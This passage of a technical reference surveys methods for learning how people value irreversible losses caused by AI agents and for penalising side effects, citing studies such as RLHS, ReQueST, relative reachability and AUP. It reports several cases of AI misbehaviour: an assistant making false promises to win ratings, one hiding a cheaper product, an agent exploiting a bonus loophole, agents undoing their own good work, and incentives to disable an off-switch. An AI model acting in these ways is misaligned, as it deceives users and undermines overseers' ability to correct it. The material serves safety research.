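Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, because raters who thought the agent was steadier than it was encouraged it to walk close to the cliffs. But in the 10% case, raters who assumed perfect control did better than those who knew the truth. The simulated raters' answers followed exactly from their beliefs, while real people's answers may not.

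### Rare disasters in clips and in words

A rater can learn about a small risk of permanent loss by watching clips or by reading a description. Psychologists have found that people treat the same risk differently depending on which they do. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered people a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by pressing a button to sample outcomes.

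Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later reviewed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 participants and confirmed the gap, though its size depends on the options. The largest cause was that people stopped sampling too early, often before seeing the rare outcome. Some of the gap remained even when there was almost no sampling error.

Raters who judge only clips are in much the same position. On the delivery robot's direct route, each trip has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. A rater who watches 50 trips has a 61% chance of never seeing this happen, and may reasonably conclude that the route is safe. A rater who reads about the 1% risk might instead give it too much weight. These experiments involved small sums of money and no permanent losses, so they show how people might misjudge the probability of a catastrophe but not how bad they would consider it.

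### How much duration and permanence count

People can also know how long something lasted and give it little weight. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked participants to hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds, during which the water warmed by about one degree but was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one. They seem to have judged each trial largely by its worst and final moments (the peak-end rule) and given little weight to its length (duration neglect).

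Participants in research on remembered pain judged it after it ended. A rater who watches a clip also judges it afterwards, so a calm last few seconds might improve the score of an agent that has done serious damage. But this research is weak evidence that raters don't care whether a loss lasts a week or forever, because the participants were remembering their own pain, while raters have to forecast somebody else's loss.

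For *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), researchers surveyed people about the side effects of two AI systems: a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning and a self-driving car that gives its passengers a rough ride. They analysed 180 valid responses for each system.

| Side effect | Share willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Robot sprays water on the wall | 77% |
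| Car drives fast over potholes | 88% |
| Car brakes hard at stop signs | 57% |

About half the respondents said the side effects would not change their trust in the system. Another 34% of respondents asked about the robot, and 43% of those asked about the car, said their trust might suffer if the problem continued. Many were also willing to help prevent the effects. About 74% would put a protective sheet in place for the robot, and nearly two thirds of those would pay $10 for it.

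The survey deliberately left out effects that threaten safety, and all three examples, such as wet walls and a brief jolt, are easy to get over. The high tolerance is therefore mostly evidence about effects that wash out, and a designer should not use it to set a penalty for deleting data. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, also exclude catastrophic effects, and they assume that people notice a side effect immediately after the action that caused it. Neither condition holds for a leaked password that an intruder uses months later.

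### What users of AI agents object to

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners said they care whether an agent's action can be undone, whether it matches what they wanted, and whether they can find out afterwards what happened.

Pochampally and colleagues measured reactions to each task. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. In another, it checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. The researchers considered this second task to have the highest stakes of all the tasks.

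| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Sending the email | Checking the assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Wish for the agent to ask first | 4.65 | 2.40 |
| Success of the task | 3.70 | 4.80 |

All 20 students complained that the agent sent the email without asking for confirmation. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused for a review.

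The researchers conclude that irreversibility combined with visibility to other people seems to matter more than high stakes alone, but they acknowledge that their design cannot separate irreversibility from visibility. The email was visible to a professor, while the assignment check produced only advice that the student could verify. The students also thought the agent did worse on the email, which may explain some of the lost trust. The researchers had classified both tasks as irreversible, so that label cannot explain the difference. None of the five tasks tested an action that is irreversible but not visible to others, such as deleting a database while nobody is watching.

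Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked 230 people with programming skills what an agent should do after it has caused harm. In 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans, participants rated each plan on eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness and how well it would prevent the problem from recurring, and then chose the plan they preferred.

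Participants generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or had smaller long-term benefits. This preference could be short-sighted, but it could also be sensible. If an intruder is copying files, cutting the connection first limits an irreversible loss. In an earlier, smaller round of the study, one participant preferred a plan because it stopped more damage right away. The ratings do not show which explanation is right, because preventing a recurrence is different from repairing a permanent loss.

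Participants often disagreed. When two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, their Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each plan had an even chance of being chosen, that would mean they agreed about 57% of the time. The choices were still useful. Li and colleagues used them to train a reward model that selects recovery plans, and they estimate that human judges would prefer the resulting recoveries to those of an unaided agent about two thirds of the time. But an average over raters who disagree this much may reflect the preferences of few of them, so the selected plan may not suit the owner of the data, who has to live with the result.

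### When caution is not a bias

A rater who turns down a good reward to avoid a small risk of permanent loss can look irrational. The standard psychological explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979. Under this theory, people give losses more weight than equal gains, and in 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the ratio at about 2.25. This might seem to justify an algorithm that treats a rater's caution as a bias and corrects for it.

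*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows that the same caution can come from ordinary reward maximisation. Chen's agent has a position on a number line, and its reward is the change in position. If it reaches zero, it suffers a catastrophe and can never recover. The agent maximises expected discounted reward and has no special dislike of losses or risk.

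In one version, the safe action always gains 1. The risky action gains 24 with 65% probability and otherwise loses 30, so it gains 5.1 on average. Judged one step at a time, the risky action is better everywhere. But the best policy plays safe in the 30 positions nearest to zero, because a single loss there would end the run and forfeit all later gains.

The best policy can also be reckless. In another version, the safe action loses 16 every time, while the risky one has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and otherwise loses 50, an average loss of 18. The best policy is to take the risky action in the 16 positions nearest to zero, where the safe action would lead to catastrophe on the next step. Chen tested 69 declining settings like this one, and in all of them the risky action was the best choice nearest to catastrophe.

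Chen also compares how much value the agent loses after a setback with how much it gains after a win. In the first version of the model, this ratio settles at about 2.23 when the agent is far from the catastrophe, close to the psychologists' 2.25. However, the match depends on the model's parameters. When wins and losses are of equal size and the discount factor is 0.95, the ratio goes from 1.55 to 4.34 as the chance of winning rises from 55% to 80%. Chen does not claim to explain human behaviour, and the model has only one dimension and two actions, with risks that the agent knows exactly. Chen also cites recent reviews of human experiments which found that the measured ratio varies with the gains and losses on offer, so an algorithm has no fixed human constant to correct for.

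It is hard to tell from a rater's choices alone whether they have weighed a permanent loss wrongly. Suppose a rater approves a risky repair that has a 40% chance of preserving a database worth 100 and otherwise destroys it at once. If the rater believes the disk is about to fail and the data would be worth only 10 without the repair, the repair is a sensible gamble with an expected value of 40. If the disk is in fact healthy, leaving it alone is worth 100, so the repair reduces the expected value by 60. The rater's attitude to risk is sound in both cases, but in the second their belief about the disk needs correcting.

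## Asking about lasting effects without causing them

A designer can learn what people think of a permanent loss without causing it by simulating the loss, asking about behaviour that never happened, choosing pairs of segments that isolate a single judgement, or asking in words. These methods are needed when there is only one database, because asking people after destroying it would be too late.

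### Showing the aftermath

An AI system can sway the forecasts of the people who rate it. A shopping assistant that falsely promises 8K resolution gets a good rating from a customer who has not yet unpacked the television. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, replace the rater's forecast with a simulated outcome:

1. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as buying one of three televisions.
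2. A world model, which predicts what happens next, simulates the result. The television might turn out to lack the resolution the user needed.
3. The rater sees the conversation and the result, and compares them with those from a second assistant.
4. A standard algorithm trains the assistant on these comparisons.

The world model can predict the result without using the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by making the future sound better than it will be.

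In the main experiments, a large language model played the user, the rater and the world model. Utility was −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. A small assistant trained on immediate feedback reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' average utility was −0.71. Training with simulated outcomes instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18.

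Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
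| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that the method produces more honest shopping advice. It is weaker evidence about feedback from people, because a language model supplied the training feedback and the participants judged the finished assistants. In a separate check, that model agreed with the majority of 30 people on all ten scenarios. Buyers could also return their purchases, so nobody faced a permanent loss.

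In the database example, showing a short aftermath is enough to change the answer of a rater who counts only what is on screen. With a one-step clip, "delete" scores 6 and "keep" scores 1, so this rater prefers "delete". If both clips run for six more steps, "keep" scores 6.79 after discounting, against 6 for "delete", and the rater chooses "keep" with a probability of 69%. If the clips run for twenty more steps instead of six, "keep" scores 19 against 6, and the rater almost always chooses it.

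Liang and colleagues also bound what an aftermath of N steps can leave out. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the difference between two scores is off by at most

γ^(N+1)·(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and later rewards between 0 and 1, an aftermath that lasts 50 steps can leave out up to 60 points of discounted reward. It must last 458 steps to bring that maximum below 1. If an intruder uses a leaked password 500 steps later, any shorter aftermath shows no harm. A written summary, such as "a year later, the data are still missing", can cover a period that long in a few words.

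### When the simulator misses the loss

The argument for simulated outcomes is that the simulator's errors do not depend on what the assistant says, though the simulator can still be wrong. When Liang and colleagues used a much weaker simulator, the assistant's own small model, average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This suggests that general inaccuracy does limited harm, but a simulator that consistently omits one kind of damage could do much more.

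Suppose the simulator wrongly restores the database after 10% of deletions. When a rater sees a restored database, "delete" scores 105 against 100 for "keep", and the rater chooses "delete" 99.3% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the rater almost never chooses it. "Delete" therefore gets about 9.9% of the votes, which the logistic formula converts to a 2.2-point lead for "keep", although the true lead is 94 points. An agent that acts on the estimated lead normally keeps the database, but deletes it if the disk space is worth 3 points more than usual to a user.

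Simulation can even make feedback worse. A rater who knows there is no backup would object to the deletion without a simulation, but may trust one that convincingly shows the data restored.

In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant, trained with simulated outcomes, mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. In this version of the method, the simulated aftermath covered only the product the customer bought, so training did not penalize the assistant for hiding the cheaper one. Training could likewise fail to penalize an agent for damaging files if the simulated aftermath never lists the files on the disk.

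A designer learning a reward function from such answers must also record the aftermath as part of the segment. If the algorithm credits the whole score to the original clip, it learns value but uses it as reward. This carries the risks that Marklund and colleagues describe for agents that confuse means with ends. The shopping assistant avoids this problem because its training uses the score directly to choose a response.

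### Asking about imagined danger

A simulator can also invent the behaviour itself. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which composes segments that never happened and asks a person to label them. It begins with a model of the environment, trained on recorded behaviour, and searches that model for four kinds of segment:

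- segments on which several copies of the learned reward model disagree;
- segments that the reward model rates highest, which expose mistakes an agent would exploit;
- segments that it rates lowest, which supply examples of danger that ordinary recordings rarely contain;
- segments unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

The person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model trains on the new labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with what the model rates high and low. An agent acts in the real environment only after that.

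Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a flat map with a goal and a trap. The agent trained in one corner and was tested from the opposite one, near the trap. The reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two simpler methods collected feedback only on behaviour recorded from the training corner, so the feedback didn't cover the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

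The conditions favoured ReQueST. A program supplied the labels, the researchers wrote the movement model by hand, and a query could jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map. When testing began in the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the same idea with real people and video. An agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall. A neural network trained on their 15,000 recordings learned to predict what the agent would see next. Contractors then spent another ten hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment, with the lowest possible score whenever it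 came close to the edge.

Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls, even in the best case, to learn to avoid the edge. The contractors' own slips caused all the falls in ReQueST's training. When the researchers removed every recording with an unsafe state and repeated the procedure, the trained agent was about as safe as before. But it collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

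For irreversible actions, the contractors' slips matter most. A fall in a simulated arena does no harm, but a single slip on a live machine could cause the loss the designer wanted to avoid. Reddy and colleagues point out that one model of the environment can serve many later tasks, which spreads the harm from any accidents during exploration. That makes sense for repairable damage, such as dents in a robot, but not for the loss of the only copy of a database.

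ReQueST also relies to some extent on warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where safe turns into unsafe almost instantly. Deleting a database is similar, because nothing looks wrong until the command runs. Recordings of careful work contain no deletions, so a model trained on them has no basis for predicting what follows one and might well show the data still in place. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn from dropping plastic cups, and a designer can similarly provide examples by deleting throwaway copies of a database.

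Reddy and colleagues' labels show which steps are unsafe, but not how bad they are. The researchers chose the reward values themselves, using 1 for a good step and −10 for an unsafe one in the map task, and 10 and −1 in a racing game. A rater who marks "delete" as unsafe therefore hasn't indicated how much benefit would justify it.

The result is also hard to check without trying it for real. The predicted video was sometimes blurry or became incoherent over long runs, so Rahtz and colleagues chose some of the reward model's settings by watching how agents performed in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this would not work for a real-world task. Those trials also exposed a loophole in a hand-written bonus for eating an apple. A sudden drop in predicted reward triggered the bonus, and the agent sometimes collected it by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

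### Pairs that end in the same state

A designer who already has recordings can learn more from them by choosing which ones to compare. In Marklund and Van Roy's grid experiment, comparing pairs that end in the same state sped up learning, because the value of the last state cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards.

This helps so much because, under the logistic formula, the information in each answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater chooses one segment. This is largest when the choice is a toss-up. Asking the informed rater about "keep" and "delete" again adds almost no information, but the same rater prefers "keep, then delete" to "delete, then wait" by only 6.94 to 6, and so chooses it 72% of the time. About 500 answers to this second question are enough to estimate the gap of 0.94 with a standard error of 0.1.

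| Pair | Same last state? | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep" or "delete" | No | The deletion bonus and the rater's estimate of the loss, mixed together |
| "Delete", or a step of waiting with the data already lost | Yes | The reward for deleting, compared with a step without the data |
| "Keep, then delete" or "delete, then wait" | Yes | The reward for a step with the data, compared with a step without them |

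Both of the same-ending pairs contain a step in the lost state. In the database example, every useful pair of this kind does, if its two segments have equal length. Two segments that end with the data intact contain only "keep", so they are identical, and so are two that end at the moment of deletion.

Recordings often stop when something goes wrong. If no segment continues past a deletion, none of the scores include the reward for being without the database. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and might give an idle server a reward of 1 whether it has all its data or none. Deleting the database would then appear to be worth 6 + 99 = 105 and keeping it 100, so an agent that plans with these rewards would delete it.

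Some segments therefore have to continue after the loss. One extra step is enough in the database example because every step without the data is equally bad. The harm from real losses varies more over time. Missing accounts may cause no trouble on the first day but will when the tax return is due, so the designer should include moments from different times after the loss.

The designer cannot learn from same-ending pairs how the rater values the loss as a whole. The informed rater and the mistaken one give the same answers to these pairs, so the designer cannot tell them apart.

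The designer can measure the loss in points by comparing segments with different endings and asking whether the rater would accept the deletion in return for an extra benefit worth x points. The mistaken rater accepts even at x = 0, while the informed rater is undecided around x = 94. Doubling x from 1 to 128 takes eight questions, and a few more between 64 and 128 narrow down the switching point. If a rater refuses at every value of x, no finite value for the loss will fit their answers.

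This approach also requires both clips to end in the same state. They can finish on the same screen even though the agent leaked a password in one of them. If the rater knows about the leak, the values of the endings no longer cancel, and if not, we can't learn anything about leaks from the rater's choice.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

The agent can also ask the owner whether it may delete the database. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a method for choosing such questions when the agent can ask only a few. The method describes the world by its features, such as whether a door is open, and the agent may change only those that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. The agent picks the questions that minimise its maximum regret, which is the largest possible gap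 in value between its plan and the best plan the user would have allowed.

Suppose an agent has to free disk space and can ask the user one question. It already has permission to move files to slower storage, which is worth 1. If the user allows them, clearing a cache would be worth 4 and deleting the database 6.

| Question | Largest shortfall if the answer is yes | Largest shortfall if the answer is no |
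|---|---|---|
| May I clear the cache? | 2 | 5 |
| May I delete the database? | 0 | 3 |

The agent asks about the database because that limits the shortfall to 3. In this example, the rule makes the agent ask first about the most tempting side effect, which is often the one a designer most wants people to consider. If the agent gets no answer, it leaves the database alone.

The weakness of this approach is that the agent can only ask about the features on its list, so if none of them records who knows a password, it never asks about leaks. The user's approval also covers only what they understood. A user might say yes to "May I remove unused data?" but no to "May I permanently delete the customer database, which has no backup?" The second wording corrects a mistaken belief that the data can be recovered, which is harder to do by choosing clips to show the user.

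### Changing how raters answer

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether researchers can get people to answer the way an algorithm assumes they will, without changing what they want. Participants compared segments from a delivery game after learning how many points everything was worth.

In one experiment, one group saw each segment's partial return, another saw its regret, and a third saw neither. Seeing either score moved people's choices towards it. Calculating these scores requires knowing the true rewards, so this method cannot work in practice, but the experiment shows that people will use such information.

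The researchers then trained people, ten in each group, to work out one of the scores themselves, and this also worked within the same game. When participants learned a score in the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game, training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning to judge regret and then a new game was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped for some scores in some settings.

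Partial return, unlike regret, does not depend on what raters believe is permanent. This is a reason to prefer the simpler instruction, which asks raters to judge by partial return, when the question is about lasting effects. The clips then have to show what happens after the loss, because raters following this instruction will not imagine it.

The evidence for this approach is mixed. In the experiment that kept the same game throughout, people trained in partial return made choices that fitted that model better, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Participants also worked from a published table of points, whereas a real rater has to decide what a lost photo collection is worth, which training in arithmetic doesn't help with.

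### Emergency stops as feedback

A person who watches an agent and presses a stop button is also giving feedback. An algorithm can treat each press as a choice to stop the agent rather than let it do what it was about to do.

Pressing the stop button reveals little about how bad the loss would be. If someone stops the agent just before "delete", the algorithm learns that the loss outweighs the bonus of 5, but the press would look the same for a loss of 6 or 6,000. If the person doesn't press the button, they may have approved or may have been looking elsewhere. Many irreversible commands also finish before anyone can react.

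Stops are still worth having as protection, and a designer can collect them more safely on replays. A rater can watch a simulated run and take as much time as they need to mark where they would have stopped it, and a late answer does no damage.

### What to try first, and signs of failure

The cheapest questions come first, and the ones that depend on a good simulator come later.

1. List the permanent effects the agent could cause and ask the owner which are acceptable. State how long each effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.
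2. Where the answer depends on the benefit, record deletions of throwaway copies and build same-ending pairs that include time after the loss. Add a few priced questions to check what raters believe.
3. Where harm appears late, show a simulated aftermath.
4. Search for imagined dangers that the list has missed, and put any that turn up through the earlier steps.
5. Keep emergency stops for live operation, where the agent may also be able to ask a mentor before it acts.

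A designer can test a question by changing one fact and asking it again. Raters first choose between "keep" and "delete" with a note that a backup will restore the data at once, then choose again with a note that there is no backup. A rater who looks ahead should go from choosing "delete" about 99% of the time to almost never choosing it. If the answers barely change, the question is not measuring what people think about permanence. A designer should expect this result from raters trained to judge only what is on screen, but with any other raters it signals a problem.

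Unanimous answers are another warning, because they show which option people prefer but not how strongly. Changing the price until people start to disagree fixes this.

Researchers can find gaps in the data by training several reward models on the same answers from different random starting points and comparing the rewards they give to a step in the lost state. If the rewards differ widely, the answers don't establish how bad that state is. Similar rewards are weaker evidence that they do, since all the models may have extrapolated beyond the data in the same way.

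A simulator needs its own test before raters see its output. The designer can run it on deletions whose outcomes are known and count how often it leaves out the loss. If it never does so in 300 varied cases, the designer can be about 95% confident that it leaves out the loss in fewer than 1% of similar cases. Even a 1% miss rate would make the 94-point gap between "keep" and "delete" look like 4.6 points, unless the algorithm allows for the simulator's mistakes.

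## Penalising lasting effects that nobody was asked about

However well a designer chooses the questions, raters will never get to consider some of the lasting effects an agent could cause. If no segment continues after a deletion, for instance, the learned rewards can make "delete" look worth 105 and "keep" 100. An impact penalty is a default for such gaps. It lowers the agent's reward for changing what it can still reach or achieve, even if nobody has said that the change would be bad. (The calculations about the database in this section are original to this reference.)

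### Task reward minus a penalty for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the general form. At every step, the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β·d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the task reward and s′ is the baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and the designer chooses the weight β.

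The penalty is more flexible than a ban because a large enough task reward can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues contrast an agent that could walk around a vase instead of breaking it with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Requiring the agent to always be able to return to its starting state would protect the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, no matter how much someone wanted it.

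The simplest deviation measure is 1 minus the agent's ability to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible action brings this measure to its maximum of 1, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step then has no reason to avoid others.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure accounts for how many states the agent can no longer reach. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the expected value of γ_r^N, where N is the number of steps on the best route and γ_r is a discount factor for travel time. R is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ_r = 1, travel time doesn't matter, and R is the probability of ever arriving.

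Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|)·Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0), summed over every state s in S.

The database has only two states. With γ_r = 0.99, deleting it has these effects:

| State to reach | Reachability with the data intact | Reachability after deletion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (intact) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L (lost) | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

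The average loss is 0.5. An agent that looks one step ahead gets 6 − 0.5β for deleting and 1 for keeping, so it keeps the data only if β exceeds 10. For an agent that plans ahead with the faulty rewards above, the threshold depends on whether the baseline makes the penalty apply once or at every step while the data are missing. If the penalty applies once, the threshold is still 10, because deletion again looks 5 points better before the penalty. If it applies at every step, the discounted penalty is 50β, so the threshold drops to 0.1.

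Counting states is a crude way to measure how much an action matters. Suppose the world consists of several files, each either present or permanently gone. Deleting any one of them rules out half of all states, so deleting an old log file gets the same penalty as deleting the database, 0.5 before weighting. Deleting a second file rules out half of the remaining states, so its penalty is only 0.25. If a task requires the agent to delete ten old logs first, the penalty for then deleting the database is about 0.0005, and the penalty weight needed to prevent that deletion rises from 10 to 10,240. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback.

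### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure what the agent could achieve rather than which states it could reach. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), is motivated by the concern that a designer may have specified the wrong goal and will want to correct it later. Broken factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of other goals may therefore also remain able to pursue the right one, even if it is not among them.

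The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Dividing by Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅) makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The agent then trains on

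R(s, a) − λ·Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s).

The single auxiliary goal in this example, "data intact", gives 1 point for every step that begins with the data in place. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attainable utility is 100 if the agent leaves the database alone and 1 if it deletes it. The penalty of 99 is divided by a scale of 100 and multiplied by λ, so deleting the database lowers the agent's reward by 0.99λ. An agent looking one step ahead keeps the data if λ exceeds about 5.05.

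Random goals protect the database less well. If each goal assigns both states a random reward between 0 and 1, about half the goals favour the state without the data, and deletion barely changes what the agent can achieve on those. With many such goals, the scaled penalty is about 0.25 and λ has to exceed about 20.

Discounting caps this measure, as it caps any loss. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) consider two states that the agent can travel between in both directions, with the longer trip taking k steps. They prove that, for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the limit is 1 if the agent can undo its action in one step, which is why AUP tolerates easily reversible actions. If undoing it takes 458 steps, the limit is 99, the same as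 the penalty for losing the database forever.

Unlike Krakovna and colleagues' main version of relative reachability, AUP penalises increases as well as decreases in what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues include increases because an agent about to be switched off could achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. But penalising increases also discourages helpful actions. If a disk will fail at the next step unless the agent copies the data now, copying raises the attainable utility of "data intact" from 1 to 100. The penalty before scaling is 99, the same as for deleting a healthy database. After scaling, the penalty is 99λ for the rescue and 0.99λ for the deletion, because the scale is 1 when doing nothing would lose the data and 100 when doing nothing would keep it.

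### The choice of baseline

An impact penalty can create bad behaviour that an agent without one would never show, and the baseline is often responsible.

| Baseline | Point of comparison | Typical failure | Database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interfering with others | The owner erases old records and the agent tries to stop it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own good work | The agent rescues data from a failing disk, collects the reward and deletes them |
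| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Missing delayed effects | The agent schedules a deletion for next week |

Krakovna and colleagues use a sushi restaurant to illustrate interference. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that has to keep the starting state within reach takes the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline fixes this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

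In another of their examples, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so rescuing it counts as a deviation that may be penalised at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which the researchers call offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents this because it penalises each action only once.

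But a comparison with the previous moment can miss delayed harm. If the agent schedules a deletion, the data are still intact immediately afterwards, so there is no penalty. By the time the job runs, the deletion will happen even if the agent does nothing, so there is no penalty then either. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what would follow if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compares this with what would follow if it had skipped the action.

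A rollout has to run long enough to include the damage. Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulated up to the ninth time step, which was enough in their small worlds but would miss the harm from a leaked password that an intruder uses 500 steps later. Krakovna and colleagues add up all future steps instead, but discounting gives such late damage almost no weight.

Doing nothing is not always safe either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car has no impact. If data survive only because an agent keeps renewing a storage lease, doing nothing would lose them, so the agent incurs no penalty for deleting them. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider finding a safe baseline for tasks that need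 continuous control an open problem.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same world, which nobody will reset. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task, such as reaching a particular state. An agent that breaks the vase can no longer earn anything for putting flowers in it.

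On its own, this reward encourages interference, because the agent could do more future tasks if nobody ate the sushi. The researchers say an agent has an interference incentive if some policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does when the task reward is zero everywhere.

To solve this, they imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy for the same length of time. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one earns its reward only when both reach the goal. The real agent therefore gains nothing from keeping tasks possible that would have become impossible anyway. The researchers prove that this removes the interference incentive when outcomes are deterministic. In that case, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

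They also found a problem with the stepwise baseline that rollouts do not fix. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalised then. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, and closing the door does not reduce its penalty. The researchers therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent had followed the baseline from the start.

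That brings back the risk of offsetting. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an earlier effect, but only the first is desirable. Lindner and colleagues explain that the agent opens the door as a means of going shopping, whereas it takes the vase off the belt to keep it intact. Krakovna and colleagues had proposed rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward could outweigh new side effects, does not suit tasks without a clear end, and gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph to protect whatever follows from completing the task, but only for tasks with a distinct goal state.

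### Early tests in grid worlds and SafeLife

Researchers first tested these methods between 2018 and 2020 in grid worlds with a few dozen squares. Turner and colleagues used five tasks, each with one side effect to avoid.

| Agent | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Returning a rescued vase to the belt | Blocking a pallet meant for someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
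| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, penalising decreases only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

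The agent without a penalty never returned the vase or blocked the pallet, so the penalties caused those failures. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalised increases. In the crate task, five random auxiliary goals were enough.

Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks agents also avoided side effects where a simple reward for reversibility failed. In one game, the agent had to collect two coins without pushing either of two boxes into a position it could not recover the box from. The coins disappeared when collected, so every solution was irreversible. The reversibility agent misplaced both boxes, while the exact future-tasks method misplaced neither. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation caused 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

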